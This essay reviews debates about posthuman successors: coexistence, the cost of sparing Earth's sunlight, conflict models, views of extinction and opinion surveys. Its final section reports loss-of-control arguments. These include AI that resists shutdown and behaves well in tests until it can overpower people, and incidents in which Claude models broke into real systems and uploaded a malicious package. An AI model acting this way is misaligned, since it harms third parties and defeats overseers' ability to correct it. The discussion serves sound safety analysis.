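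Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like this one leave out resistance. In them, every feedback pushes society further towards catastrophe, and hardly anyone organises to stop it. Jedlička argues that real people interpret what is happening to them and form movements, which can slow a technology down or reverse its course. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that the same pressures would be weakening every institution they might use. Their answer is convincing about a late stage, when people have no labour to withhold, but Jedlička's objection is much stronger about the early years, when strikes and elections would still work.

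### The price of leaving Earth alone

Defenders of coexistence can argue that law would protect humans. Posthumans would need rules about property and contracts to deal with each other, and they might hesitate to cancel one group's rights for fear of setting a precedent. Humans who owned part of the posthuman economy could then live on the income. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough, and mention an argument that English landowners lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting from a strong position. But the landowners survived, and some of their descendants are still very rich, so the example is better evidence that humans would lose relative power than that they would go extinct.

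Defenders can also argue that posthumans would look after humans out of moral concern. Most of us believe that we owe care to people who can't work, and the first uploads would have parents and friends who had stayed biological. Rubin replies that beings who redesign themselves may not choose to keep their compassion. He also cites Kurzweil's estimate that about half the computing power of a robot world would go to security, which suggests a dangerous world. But posthumans who had to defend themselves from each other could still be kind to humans.

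Posthumans' moral concern could itself harm us if they agreed with Shiller that resources should go to the beings with better lives. According to Torres, Yudkowsky once wondered aloud whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. We would be safer with posthumans who respected our rights or were fond of us than with ones who impartially maximised welfare.

The most popular reply is that posthumans wouldn't need to be very kind to let ordinary humans survive, because Earth is so small. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, asks why a superintelligence in conflict with us would stay here when the solar system has so much matter and energy elsewhere.

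The amount of sunlight at stake is easy to calculate. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. At Earth's distance *d*, about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, the Sun's light has spread out over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth's share is therefore

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. If posthumans surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they would have to give up only that much energy to leave a gap for us. The gap would need to follow Earth around its orbit. Leaving a permanent ring open along the whole orbit would be simpler but would cost nearly 100,000 times as much, which is still only about 0.004% of the Sun's output.

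### Why a low price may not be enough

In MIRI's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the institute's founder, Yudkowsky, answers that nobody makes a sacrifice just because it is small. The businessman Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, could easily send you $77, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of his fortune, but he almost certainly won't, because he has no particular wish to. Posthumans who left a gap for Earth would have slightly less energy for everything else they wanted, and they would have no reason to accept that unless they valued something on Earth.

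We also couldn't count on being able to buy the sunlight. David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this doesn't guarantee the weaker party will earn enough to live on. If your day's work were worth $1 to posthumans and the land and energy that kept you alive were worth $5 to them, they would gain more by taking the land and energy than by hiring you. Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the price of their hay.

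Yudkowsky's conclusion applies to superintelligences that don't care about us. A reader also stressed this condition when the essay appeared on LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. Yudkowsky accepts that his conclusion would change if they did care. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need only 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Anyone who wanted to keep us alive could do so without drawing on the rest of the solar system.

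This refutes the claim that we would be safe merely because space is big. But saving us would take only a small share of posthumans' resources, which reduces how much they would have to care about us. Only extraordinary devotion would save us if it took half of everything they had, but at one part in 2.2 billion, a mild liking might be enough. It would be surprising if a civilisation of former humans had no such liking for us.

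Sparing Earth may not always require posthumans to give up so little. *On Eating the Sun* points out that a future civilisation might want the Sun's mass as well as its light, as material for computers. Posthumans who took the Sun apart would have to light and warm Earth in some other way. The calculation also assumes that they already control the Sun's output, but at first they would have little beyond Earth's land, power stations and mines. *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that even living things would be tempting as fuel, since burning a square metre of them might yield about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though its author gives that figure from memory and hasn't rechecked it. If an early burst of energy let posthumans expand sooner, they would gain most from using up Earth while humans still lived there.

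### Values and competition

The sunlight argument depends on posthumans caring about humans at least slightly. Gradual disempowerment is mainly about competition, and could happen even if nearly everyone wished humans well, because those who spent money on humans would be outcompeted by those who didn't.

Competition endangers humans more when posthumans must give up more to keep them alive. A company or country that set aside half of Earth's farmland for people might well lose to rivals that covered theirs with data centres. A civilisation would be very unlikely to lose a contest because it gave up one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. Competition is therefore most dangerous early on, and posthumans who got through that period without destroying us could later be generous with almost no loss to themselves.

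But someone would also have to enforce the generosity. If 99 posthuman groups wanted to leave Earth alone and one wanted the sunlight, the 99 would have to be able and willing to stop it. Yudkowsky expects at least one such group, because a company whose AI was content with a single solar panel would consider that AI a failure and build a more ambitious one. Torres's fourth premise is too strong as a general law about rulers, but it becomes much more believable if a single powerful group that wants what we have is enough to endanger humanity.

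### Whether people would fight

In an essay published on 14 October 2026, Torres asked whether all this might lead to war. The essay responds to "AI 2040", a scenario co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In Torres's description, people willingly give all power to virtuous superintelligences, which then create a utopia for them. This is a handover, the deliberate transfer of ultimate control over the future from humans to AI. Teslo, writing three weeks after moving to San Francisco, found that many people there regard a handover as one of the better outcomes.

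Torres thinks advocates of a posthuman future have neglected the transition to it. By Torres's account, nearly all of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want superintelligence or any other digital posthumans to take over. Torres strongly doubts that people will change their minds once they understand what is on offer, as the advocates may hope. Torres presents the danger of conflict as a hypothesis about what might happen, and says that opponents should use only debate and persuasion.

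The figure of 8.3 billion is rhetorical and doesn't come from a survey. People may also reject an outcome yet accept every change that leads to it. Torres's warning conflicts with Rubin's on this point. If the transition happens through small improvements that people like, they may never see anything to fight about. War is more likely if the change is sudden or if somebody announces it, as an open handover would require.

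Jedlička argues that people who expect a technological singularity could cause a "social singularity", a sharp break in society brought on by that expectation, before any posthumans exist. Similarly, bank customers who fear that a sound bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. If enough people decided that coexistence was impossible, they might attack data centres or laboratories, which would give the other side a reason to treat them as a threat.

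In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard model of why states fight to analyse conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human ability. War harms both sides, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because they misjudge each other's strength or can't trust each other to keep to it. Goldstein expects both problems to be especially likely with AI, partly because AI systems' abilities are hard to measure and how they work is hard to understand.

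The problem of trust is worse when one side is growing stronger. If humans had a 30% chance of winning a war for control of Earth's resources, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of the total, humans could expect 20% from war and their opponents 60%. Both would do better from any deal that gave humans between 20% and 40%. But if everyone knew that the humans' chance of winning would soon fall to 5%, their opponents could then expect 85% from war and would have no reason to leave humans more than 15%. Humans who foresaw this might fight now for an expected 20%, even though a lasting deal at 30% would have been better for both sides.

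### What history can show

Both sides in this debate use history. Yudkowsky notes that Native Americans could have traded peacefully with Europeans, but the Europeans valued their land more than their labour, so opportunities for trade don't always protect the weaker party. But Native Americans survived, and their descendants have won back some rights, partly by appealing to their conquerors' laws and consciences.

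The horse is a closer parallel for a population that loses its economic use. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. The number of horses later partly recovered because people were fond of them and enjoyed riding them, but it remained below its earlier level, and humans controlled how the horses lived.

Ćirković's example of bacteria shows that newer forms of life don't always eliminate older ones. But bacteria can live almost anywhere and multiply very quickly, and the rest of life depends on them. Humans living beside posthumans would have none of these advantages.

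Past cases show that coexistence sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds, and they suggest why. They can't give a probability for posthumans, because in every past conquest the stronger side was human, needed food and workers, and could feel pity or shame. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that institutions have always needed people, so nobody has seen how they behave without that need. Jedlička also treats historical comparisons as guides to what might happen rather than as forecasts.

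### What would make coexistence credible

A promise from the first posthumans would not be enough, because they could edit their own minds or lose power to others who had promised nothing. Humans would need protection that would last even if posthumans' values changed, or a way to prevent that change.

One possibility, which Torres once favoured, is a single authority strong enough to restrain everyone else. In *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (2019), Torres argued that, as destructive technology spread, the only plausible escape was a "supersingleton", a world government run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract. Such a ruler could end the competition that makes coexistence fragile, but coexistence would then depend on its values. *The Singleton Paradox* adds that an AI this powerful might either abolish war or start a catastrophic one between those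 who had it and those still trying to build their own.

Kulveit and colleagues prefer to keep people influential. They suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, limiting the assets that AI systems can own, and taxing AI's revenue to pay for human participation. People might also have AI delegates to argue for their interests at machine speed. But Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more wealth is lost to such rules, the more companies will want to evade them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. They admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

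Separation might be easier to maintain than shared institutions. Posthumans could live elsewhere in the solar system and leave Earth, with its sunlight, to ordinary humans. Violations would be easy to see, and after the early years posthumans would give up very little by keeping to the arrangement. They would still have to police each other, and ordinary humans, with no power to enforce the arrangement, would be living on something like Rubin's reservation, but with a whole planet to themselves.

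Goldstein's problem of trust affects all of these arrangements. People could make an agreement more credible by keeping control of something posthumans needed, such as chip factories or power stations, and by insisting on inspections of posthumans' capabilities. Both kinds of leverage would shrink as posthumans learned to supply themselves. Humans would have the most power to set terms before they created any posthumans, because they could still decide not to create them.

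## Whether replacement by flourishing successors would be a loss

If coexistence failed, ordinary humans might be replaced by successors who were conscious, happy and wise, and who treated each other better than we do and remembered us fondly. Some people would call this the best thing our species ever did, and others would call it a catastrophe even if nobody had suffered. They disagree partly because they have different ideas of what makes human extinction bad.

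### Three views of extinction

Torres sorts these ideas into three families by distinguishing the process of Going Extinct from the condition of Being Extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but the families differ in how they judge the condition itself.

Equivalence theorists think extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. On their view, a war that killed everyone would be the worst possible war because it would have the most victims, but the end of the species would not make it any worse. If people all freely chose to have no children, nothing bad would have happened. Jan Narveson, who thought we should make existing people happy rather than create new happy people, concluded in 1967 that we have no duty to keep humanity going. Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory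 that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. If extinction did no involuntary harm to anyone alive, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it.

Further-loss theorists think that Being Extinct would also be bad. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild.

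Pro-extinctionists, such as radical environmentalists and pessimists who believe life contains too much suffering, think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Hardly any recommend killing. The philosopher David Benatar accepts only what he calls a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children. The motto of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement is "May we live long and die out".

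Further-loss theorists have named many things that would disappear with humanity. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), the sole survivor of a plague mourns poetry, science, music and laughter. Other writers regret that projects such as a complete theory of the universe would be left unfinished. Jonas thought humans are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility, so morality might disappear too. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that everyone who had ever lived would die a "second death", because nobody would remember them.

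These are good reasons to dread an empty world, but flourishing successors could finish our work in physics, keep the museums open, take responsibility for what they did and remember the dead.

### The total view and its numbers

The further loss that longtermists stress most is the people who would never live. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan supposed that humanity might last another 10 million years with a steady population and an average lifespan of 100 years. That would mean about 500 trillion more people.

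Digital people could be far more numerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a civilisation that surrounded every star it could reach with solar collectors and used the energy for computing. He estimated that it could perform at least 10⁸⁵ operations over the stars' lifetimes. If running a mind for a hundred years takes about 10²⁷ operations, that would be enough for 10⁵⁸ lives.

These numbers matter most on the total view, which holds that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing. The possible 10⁵⁸ digital lives outnumber the 8.3 billion people alive now by a factor of more than 10⁴⁸. If each digital life were as good as one of ours, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁸ would be worth more than saving everyone on Earth. Some people take this as a reason to work on extinction risk, and others as a sign that the total view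 is wrong.

The total view gives no reason to want the 10⁵⁸ people to be human. If the resources needed for one happy human could instead support ten digital people, each with 100 times as much wellbeing, replacing that human would multiply the wellbeing by 1,000. The same would be true of every other human, down to the last. In 1974 Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that got so much happiness out of everything it consumed that we would have to sacrifice ourselves to it. Digital people might be utility monsters in this sense.

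Someone who cares only about wellbeing could stop short of replacing the last human by wanting to be fair to groups as well as individuals. On this view, extra wellbeing adds less to the goodness of the world when it goes to a group that already has a lot. Suppose that a group's contribution is the square root of its total wellbeing, and that digital people turn resources into wellbeing 1,000 times as efficiently as humans. If humans get a share *x* of all resources, the best division is the one that maximises

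√*x* + √(1,000 × (1 − *x*)),

which happens when *x* = 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the contribution were the logarithm of a group's wellbeing instead, the best division would be half each. Even 0.1% would be a generous allowance compared with Earth's share of sunlight. But the result depends on counting humans as one group and digital people as another. If digital people formed a thousand distinct peoples, each would have its own claim and ours would shrink.

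Some further-loss theorists would also regret a future in which humans survived unchanged. In a passage Torres quotes, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander warned in October 2026 that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". People who think this way would find it much worse to lose what humans might become than to lose humans as they are.

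### Four ways for humanity to end

The table compares four endings. In the first two, everyone freely decides to have no children, and the last humans die of old age. In the other two, machines kill everyone. The fourth column is for people who think that humanity in particular is worth keeping, and the last is for pessimists such as Benatar.

| Ending | Equivalence view | Total view | Humanity in particular matters | Pessimistic pro-extinctionism |
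|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childlessness, with nothing after | Not bad | An enormous loss | A great loss | Better than continuing |
| Childlessness, then flourishing digital successors | Not bad | Better than human survival, if the successors have more wellbeing | Still a loss, though a smaller one | Good that humans are gone, but bad to create new beings who can suffer |
| Killing, then flourishing successors | Terrible, because of the killing | The successors' wellbeing could outweigh the killing | Terrible, with a further loss | Terrible killing, and the successors don't make up for it |
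| Killing, then mindless machines | As terrible as the row above | The worst of the four | The worst of the four | Terrible killing, but a better condition afterwards |

An equivalence theorist judges each case by whether anyone was harmed on the way, so the verdict changes between the second and third rows. On the total view, the verdict depends on the successors' experiences, so it changes between the third and fourth. Only people who value humanity in particular would regret the second ending for humanity's sake.

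The total view therefore gives weak grounds for opposing violent successors if they are happy. Its defenders can add a rule against killing people for the greater good, as many longtermists do, but the rule doesn't follow from the total view. The equivalence view gives strong grounds for opposing violence but none for opposing a gentle replacement that everybody accepted.

The line between the second and third endings can also be hard to draw. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children. If it used honest arguments and coerced nobody, an equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection. If it manipulated people, their choice would only appear voluntary. Torres also considers a superintelligence that kills everybody instantly, painlessly and without warning. Equivalence theorists would disagree with one another about this case, because some of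 them agree with Epicurus that death can't harm the person who dies.

### How Torres can oppose replacement

Torres is an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications", and accepts that human extinction would not be bad in itself if it were truly voluntary. But in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres calls themself a humanist, meaning someone who opposes any posthumans replacing or marginalising our species within the next few centuries or millennia. These positions seem to conflict, because the second has no exception for a replacement that everyone wants.

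Torres can partly reconcile them by arguing that nobody is offering a voluntary replacement, since an equivalence theorist can oppose an involuntary one as strongly as anyone. In the same article, Torres contrasts most pessimists and environmentalists, who insist that extinction be voluntary, with technologists whose plans would allow AI to take over against our will.

Dying out could also hurt people even if nobody killed them. Torres calls this the "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis". After most disasters, people can console each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, but they couldn't say that about extinction. The last generations might be lonely and hopeless, and Benatar thinks their lives could be so miserable that people might be justified in having a few more children to make the ending gentler. This may be why Torres also writes that catastrophes that cause extinction differ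 in kind from others, although elsewhere Torres says equivalence theorists see only a difference of degree.

A voluntary extinction need not be unanimous. If birth rates stayed below replacement for long enough, humanity would die out even though many people had children. The population might also become too small to have the genetic diversity it needed to continue, with estimates of the minimum ranging from 150 to 40,000 people. Some of the last humans would then face an extinction they had not chosen. Kind successors could reduce the harm by keeping them company and caring for them in old age, but someone who had hoped for human grandchildren would still be disappointed.

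In a footnote, Torres expresses sympathy for some further-loss views, including one called "humanism". Such a view could supply the missing objection to a painless and unanimous replacement, but Torres would then need to say what further loss made the replacement bad. Without a further loss, Torres's good reasons for opposing nearly every replacement anyone is likely to attempt don't apply to universal uploading that everyone freely chose.

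### Agar on the goods of a species

Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) defends species-relativism, the view that some experiences and goods are valuable to members of one species but not to those of another. A dog can smell far more than we can and may get great satisfaction from sniffing a lamp post, but we have no reason to envy the dog or adopt its values. Agar thinks we likewise have no reason to adopt the values of posthumans, even if their minds are superior to ours.

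*Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes Bostrom as agreeing that something isn't valuable to us merely because some posthuman would value it, since posthumans can make mistakes too. But he points to the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once fully acquainted with it. On this theory, our values depend on our own dispositions, yet we might have to become posthuman to discover some of them, just as someone who has never heard music might still be the sort of person who would love it.

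Bostrom's reply works for goods we could come to appreciate while remaining recognisably ourselves. It is less persuasive if the change also gave us new dispositions, because almost anything could be a value for us if we first became creatures who liked it. Agar could say that this includes the dog's pleasures.

Species-relativism explains why human friendship, for example, can be precious to us even if some other creature has no use for it, but not why there should always be humans to enjoy it. If the last humans had lived full lives and chosen not to have children, no human would be missing out. The successors could also use the same argument to say that their goods were valuable to them, even if we couldn't see why. Agar gives us a good reason not to trade our lives for theirs, but the loss he describes is a loss by human standards, which leaves open how much those standards should count.

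### Williams and the charge of speciesism

Larry Page reportedly called Musk a speciesist for favouring humans, as though he had confessed to a kind of racism. The argument behind the charge runs:

1. It is wrong to give someone's interests less weight because of their race.
2. Species matters no more than race does in deciding how much someone's interests count.
3. So it is wrong to give a digital person's interests less weight because they aren't human.
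4. So we have no good reason to prefer a human future to one in which digital people flourish at least as much.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who leads the pro-technology movement "effective accelerationism", gave a looser version in an interview that Truthdig quotes. He said our genes make us prefer our family, then our tribe and nation, then "team human", and that it wasn't clear to him why humans should be the final form of living beings.

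The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. We can owe digital people equal consideration once they exist without being obliged to create them, just as couples who would love any child they had may decide to have none. Not creating someone doesn't discriminate against them. The argument has much more force once digital people exist, because preferring humans could then mean switching somebody off.

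Williams went further in "The Human Prejudice" (2006) and defended the preference itself. He thought that people who call it a prejudice often imagine a cosmic viewpoint from which every creature's importance can be measured. If there is no such viewpoint, humans are neither important nor unimportant to the universe. They are important to us, and we can care about them without believing that we are superior to anyone else. He also thought the comparison with racism was misleading. Racists usually feel they need to invent some further fact about the people they despise, such as stupidity, whereas "it's a human being" is already a reason to pull a stranger out of a river.

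Williams then imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who know our history well and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. A utilitarian who agreed with their calculations would have to help them. He thought the proper question for the utilitarian would then be "Which side are you on?"

The question is stirring, but people have also asked it in wars between nations and ethnic groups, often to silence anyone who doubted their side was right. Loyalty can justify a lot, but not everything. A mother may spend her money on her own children rather than on needier strangers, but she may not steal a stranger's kidney for them. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify declining to make successors or defending ourselves against them, but it would be a weak excuse for mistreating harmless ones.

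It is also not always clear who is on our side. Williams's aliens have no ties to us, but an uploaded grandmother who still calls her family every week might seem to them to be on their side. Some successors could have a claim to our loyalty if it rests on shared history and affection. Basing loyalty on biology alone would avoid this, but Williams's defence would then begin to resemble the prejudice he distinguished it from.

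### Scheffler on wanting things to last

In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler observes that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, which he calls a "conservative dimension of valuing" in a passage Torres quotes. His argument doesn't require anyone to take sides. Somebody who claimed to love a forest but didn't care whether it was there next year would not really love it. We value singing, close friendships, family celebrations and jokes, all of which depend on people being around. So part of what shocks us about extinction is how much else would disappear.

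Suppose a museum offers to burn a painting you love and replace it with a slightly better one. You could admit that the new one is better and still refuse, because you want to keep this painting rather than maximize the beauty on the wall. If we value humanity in the same way, its replacement would be a loss no matter how happy our successors were. This is the best answer so far to the second row of the table, because it doesn't depend on anyone being harmed or on humans being superior.

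But the argument applies only to the things we value, and some of them could outlast *Homo sapiens*. Digital successors might sing, tell jokes and hold family celebrations. The more they resembled us, the less of what we value would be lost. If they were uploads of real people, Scheffler's observation might even be a reason to welcome them, since they could preserve particular friendships that death would otherwise end.

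Valuing a thing gives us a reason to keep it, but not an absolute duty. Parents who love having a toddler don't try to stop the child from growing up. They accept the loss because growing up is good for the child and is what toddlers normally do. A defender of transformation could say the same about humanity. The argument is much less plausible for succession by AI, because the AI would replace humans instead of being what they grew into.

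### Hughes on enhanced humans and machine minds

This difference between transforming humans and replacing them has led Agar's old opponent, the sociologist James Hughes, to change his mind about part of the argument. *Humanity's End* criticised Hughes by name, along with Kurzweil, Bostrom and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, an essay of 24 October 2026, Hughes (2026) still rejects Agar's case against radically enhanced humans, but now thinks it is a strong case against creating alien machine minds.

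Agar feared that enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from ours and rule us, perhaps kindly, by means we couldn't understand. Hughes answers that this would have no sharp starting point, since glasses, vaccines and cochlear implants haven't produced a new species. He imagines a woman who gets a brain implant for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing. She is still somebody's daughter and still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Enhanced humans would also arrive one at a time, through medical systems that a democracy can regulate and pay for.

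Hughes thinks that superintelligent machines would arrive all at once and serve their makers' profits, and that even the engineers who built them wouldn't understand them. Evolution has explored only a small part of the range of possible minds, and machines could fall anywhere in that range. He therefore proposes what he calls a conservative immigration policy for machines. A democratic state would judge their values and behaviour cautiously and gradually extend their legal status as they earned trust, possibly as far as legal personhood. Hughes acknowledges the irony, since he supports open borders for human migrants, but says that we already know what human migrants are.

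He also answers the charge of speciesism. For more than 30 years he has argued for widening the moral circle to include any being with enough sentience, whatever its species. He now adds that newcomers must be willing to live with the existing members in rough equality, under moral rules that each side can understand. He writes that widening the circle doesn't require letting newcomers murder or subjugate the people already in it.

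Hughes is persuasive about present machines and legal caution, but his contrast between humans who change gradually and machines that arrive suddenly is weaker. Companies have released AI systems in successive versions for years, and governments could license them one at a time, as they do medicines. Gradual enhancement could also lead as far from present humanity as any machine if it continued long enough. The woman with the implant is still someone's daughter, but after 50 further upgrades her descendants might have as little in common with us as Agar feared.

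Hughes's conditions concern how a newcomer thinks and behaves rather than what it is made of, so a machine could meet them. If successors were conscious, wise and willing to live as our equals, he would have no reason to exclude them, though he would want good evidence first. He also thinks that it makes no difference to the universe who wins, and that a morality should centre on the kinds of consciousness that create morality, which might eventually include wise machines. His essay is a strong argument against being pushed aside by strangers, but it gives little reason to object if humans chose to have no children and left the world to machines they had come to trust.

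### How people judge extinction and replacement

Philosophers' views about extinction may be unusual, so psychologists have asked other people. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned Parfit's comparison into an experiment with 1,251 British participants. One group ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most put them in that order, and the researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

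Only 23% chose the second difference, so most people did not think extinction uniquely bad. This resembles an equivalence view, but people with other views could have given the same answer. In deaths alone, the first difference is 80% of the population and the second is 20%. Someone who added up the losses would choose the second only if they thought losing humanity's future was worse than another 60% of the world's people dying. A person who thought that loss was as bad as a billion deaths would still have answered like an equivalence theorist.

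Other groups read different versions. When the catastrophes made people sterile instead of killing them, 47% thought total extinction uniquely bad. The figure was 50% among those reminded to consider humanity's long-term future, and 77% among those told that survivors would have a long future with no war or sadness. Results were similar in a sample of 855 Americans, with 19% in the basic version and 67% in the utopian one, but the rise to 29% in the sterility version could have been due to chance. Among 71 people committed to reducing existential risk, 86% of those who gave the usual ranking in the basic version thought extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

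Many people therefore seem to recognise a further loss when someone points it out. The sterility version comes closest to the first row of the table, but nobody in that version chose to be childless, and participants may have been thinking of the grief of people who can't have children.

More recent surveys suggest that people object to more than the deaths. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 and then 251 Americans, and 143 people in China. In each sample, 66% to 70% said that extinction within 100 years would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. People thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad. The reasons they endorsed most were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future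 generations, and the pain of those who died. Successors could preserve the progress, but the parties dispute whether they would count as the future generations.

No published survey seems to ask people directly whether they would mind if flourishing successors replaced humanity, though some ask about creating such beings. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2024) drew on 3,500 responses from American adults. In 2023, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans, yet 71% agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect. These answers are consistent if people think we may decline to make digital people but must treat them decently once they exist.

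Americans may not like the idea of humans themselves becoming posthuman much better. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), which reports a related survey of 1,099 adults, found strong support for banning AI-enhanced humans and general opposition to mind uploading. All these answers are from 2023, before most people had much experience of capable AI. People could also oppose a technology because they fear it would go wrong, in which case their opposition reveals little about how they would judge successors who turned out well. Researchers could test how people would judge such successors by rewriting the utopian story from the 2019 experiment so that everyone living happily in it was digital.

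## How these critiques compare with the fear of losing control

Most people who fear that AI will end humanity are worried about companies building machines nobody can stop, not about willing uploads or flourishing successors. The best-known statement of this fear is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute that Yudkowsky founded.

### From capable machines to human extinction

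The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies will eventually build systems that are better than people at science, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. Training doesn't reliably determine what such a system will try to achieve.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, and harder to achieve after being shut down.
4. So a system with unintended goals would probably seek power and resist attempts to stop or correct it.
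5. People would lose that contest, because the system would be better than they are at everything that decides it.
6. They would then have no control over the world, and would probably die.

The second premise depends on how developers make modern AI. They start with billions of adjustable numbers, and a training program repeatedly makes small changes to them that improve the score the system's behaviour receives. Nobody writes the system's goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy. We then used our intelligence to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. A superintelligence would have far more new options than we do, so what it wanted could differ even more from what its training rewarded.

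The third premise doesn't require a machine to hate people or fear death. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. People might die because machines took the land and energy they need to live, or because machines acted to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

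The fourth step is the weakest. We may not know what goals training produces, but that doesn't make them as strange as goals picked at random from all possible ones. AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, and developers can test and retrain them, which evolution could not do with us. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objects that the argument assumes a machine that pursues one narrow goal with total consistency, whereas real models have a messier, more humanlike psychology. He still takes a milder version of the danger seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people can retrain a system only until it is powerful enough to overpower them, after which any error in its goals is permanent. A clever system might behave well in tests until it reaches that point.

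### What AI systems have done so far

In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published the second *International AI Safety Report*. They found wide disagreement about how likely a loss of control is. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities this would require, although some of those abilities were improving. They also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

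*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) provides more worrying evidence. It examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

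These cases support the second premise, since careful developers got behaviour they didn't want. They support the fourth step less, because the models were trying to finish tasks people had set rather than gaining power for their own purposes.

Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", but its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason will weaken as the models improve.

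None of this is evidence about posthuman values. When a model hacks a server to complete a test, that doesn't show that it would try to replace humanity or encourage anyone to upload. Rubin and Torres would still worry even if AI had a perfect safety record, because their concern is what people will ask obedient machines to do.

### Where alignment helps and where it doesn't

| | Fear of losing control | Anti-transhumanist critique |
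|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | AI pursues goals nobody intended, and disempowers or kills people | Posthumans replace ordinary humans, or people give up what made their lives human |
| Does alignment remove it? | Yes, if it works and lasts | No, because an aligned AI could help to create posthumans |
| Who causes it? | Developers, by mistake and often under pressure from rivals | People who want a posthuman future, and perhaps everyone who accepts it one improvement at a time |
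| What does success look like? | AI that people can direct and correct | Humans still being born, living recognisably human lives and governing themselves |
| Which policy follows? | Safety research, testing, and often a halt until superintelligence is safe | Limits on superintelligence, uploading or enhancement, perhaps permanent ones |

The critics in the right-hand column disagree with each other. Kass would object to a pill that stopped ageing even if no computer had helped design it, while Torres might permit some changes to embryos.

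If the users of an obedient superintelligence asked it to cure their ageing and then to upload them, someone who feared only a loss of control would not object, but Kass, Rubin and the Vatican would think the machine had helped humanity to destroy itself.

Humans could also lose control without going extinct. A superintelligence might seize power from its makers, ban uploading and look after *Homo sapiens* on a pleasant, well-run Earth for a million years. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Musk still expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors". Political critics would hate such a future for reasons other than extinction.

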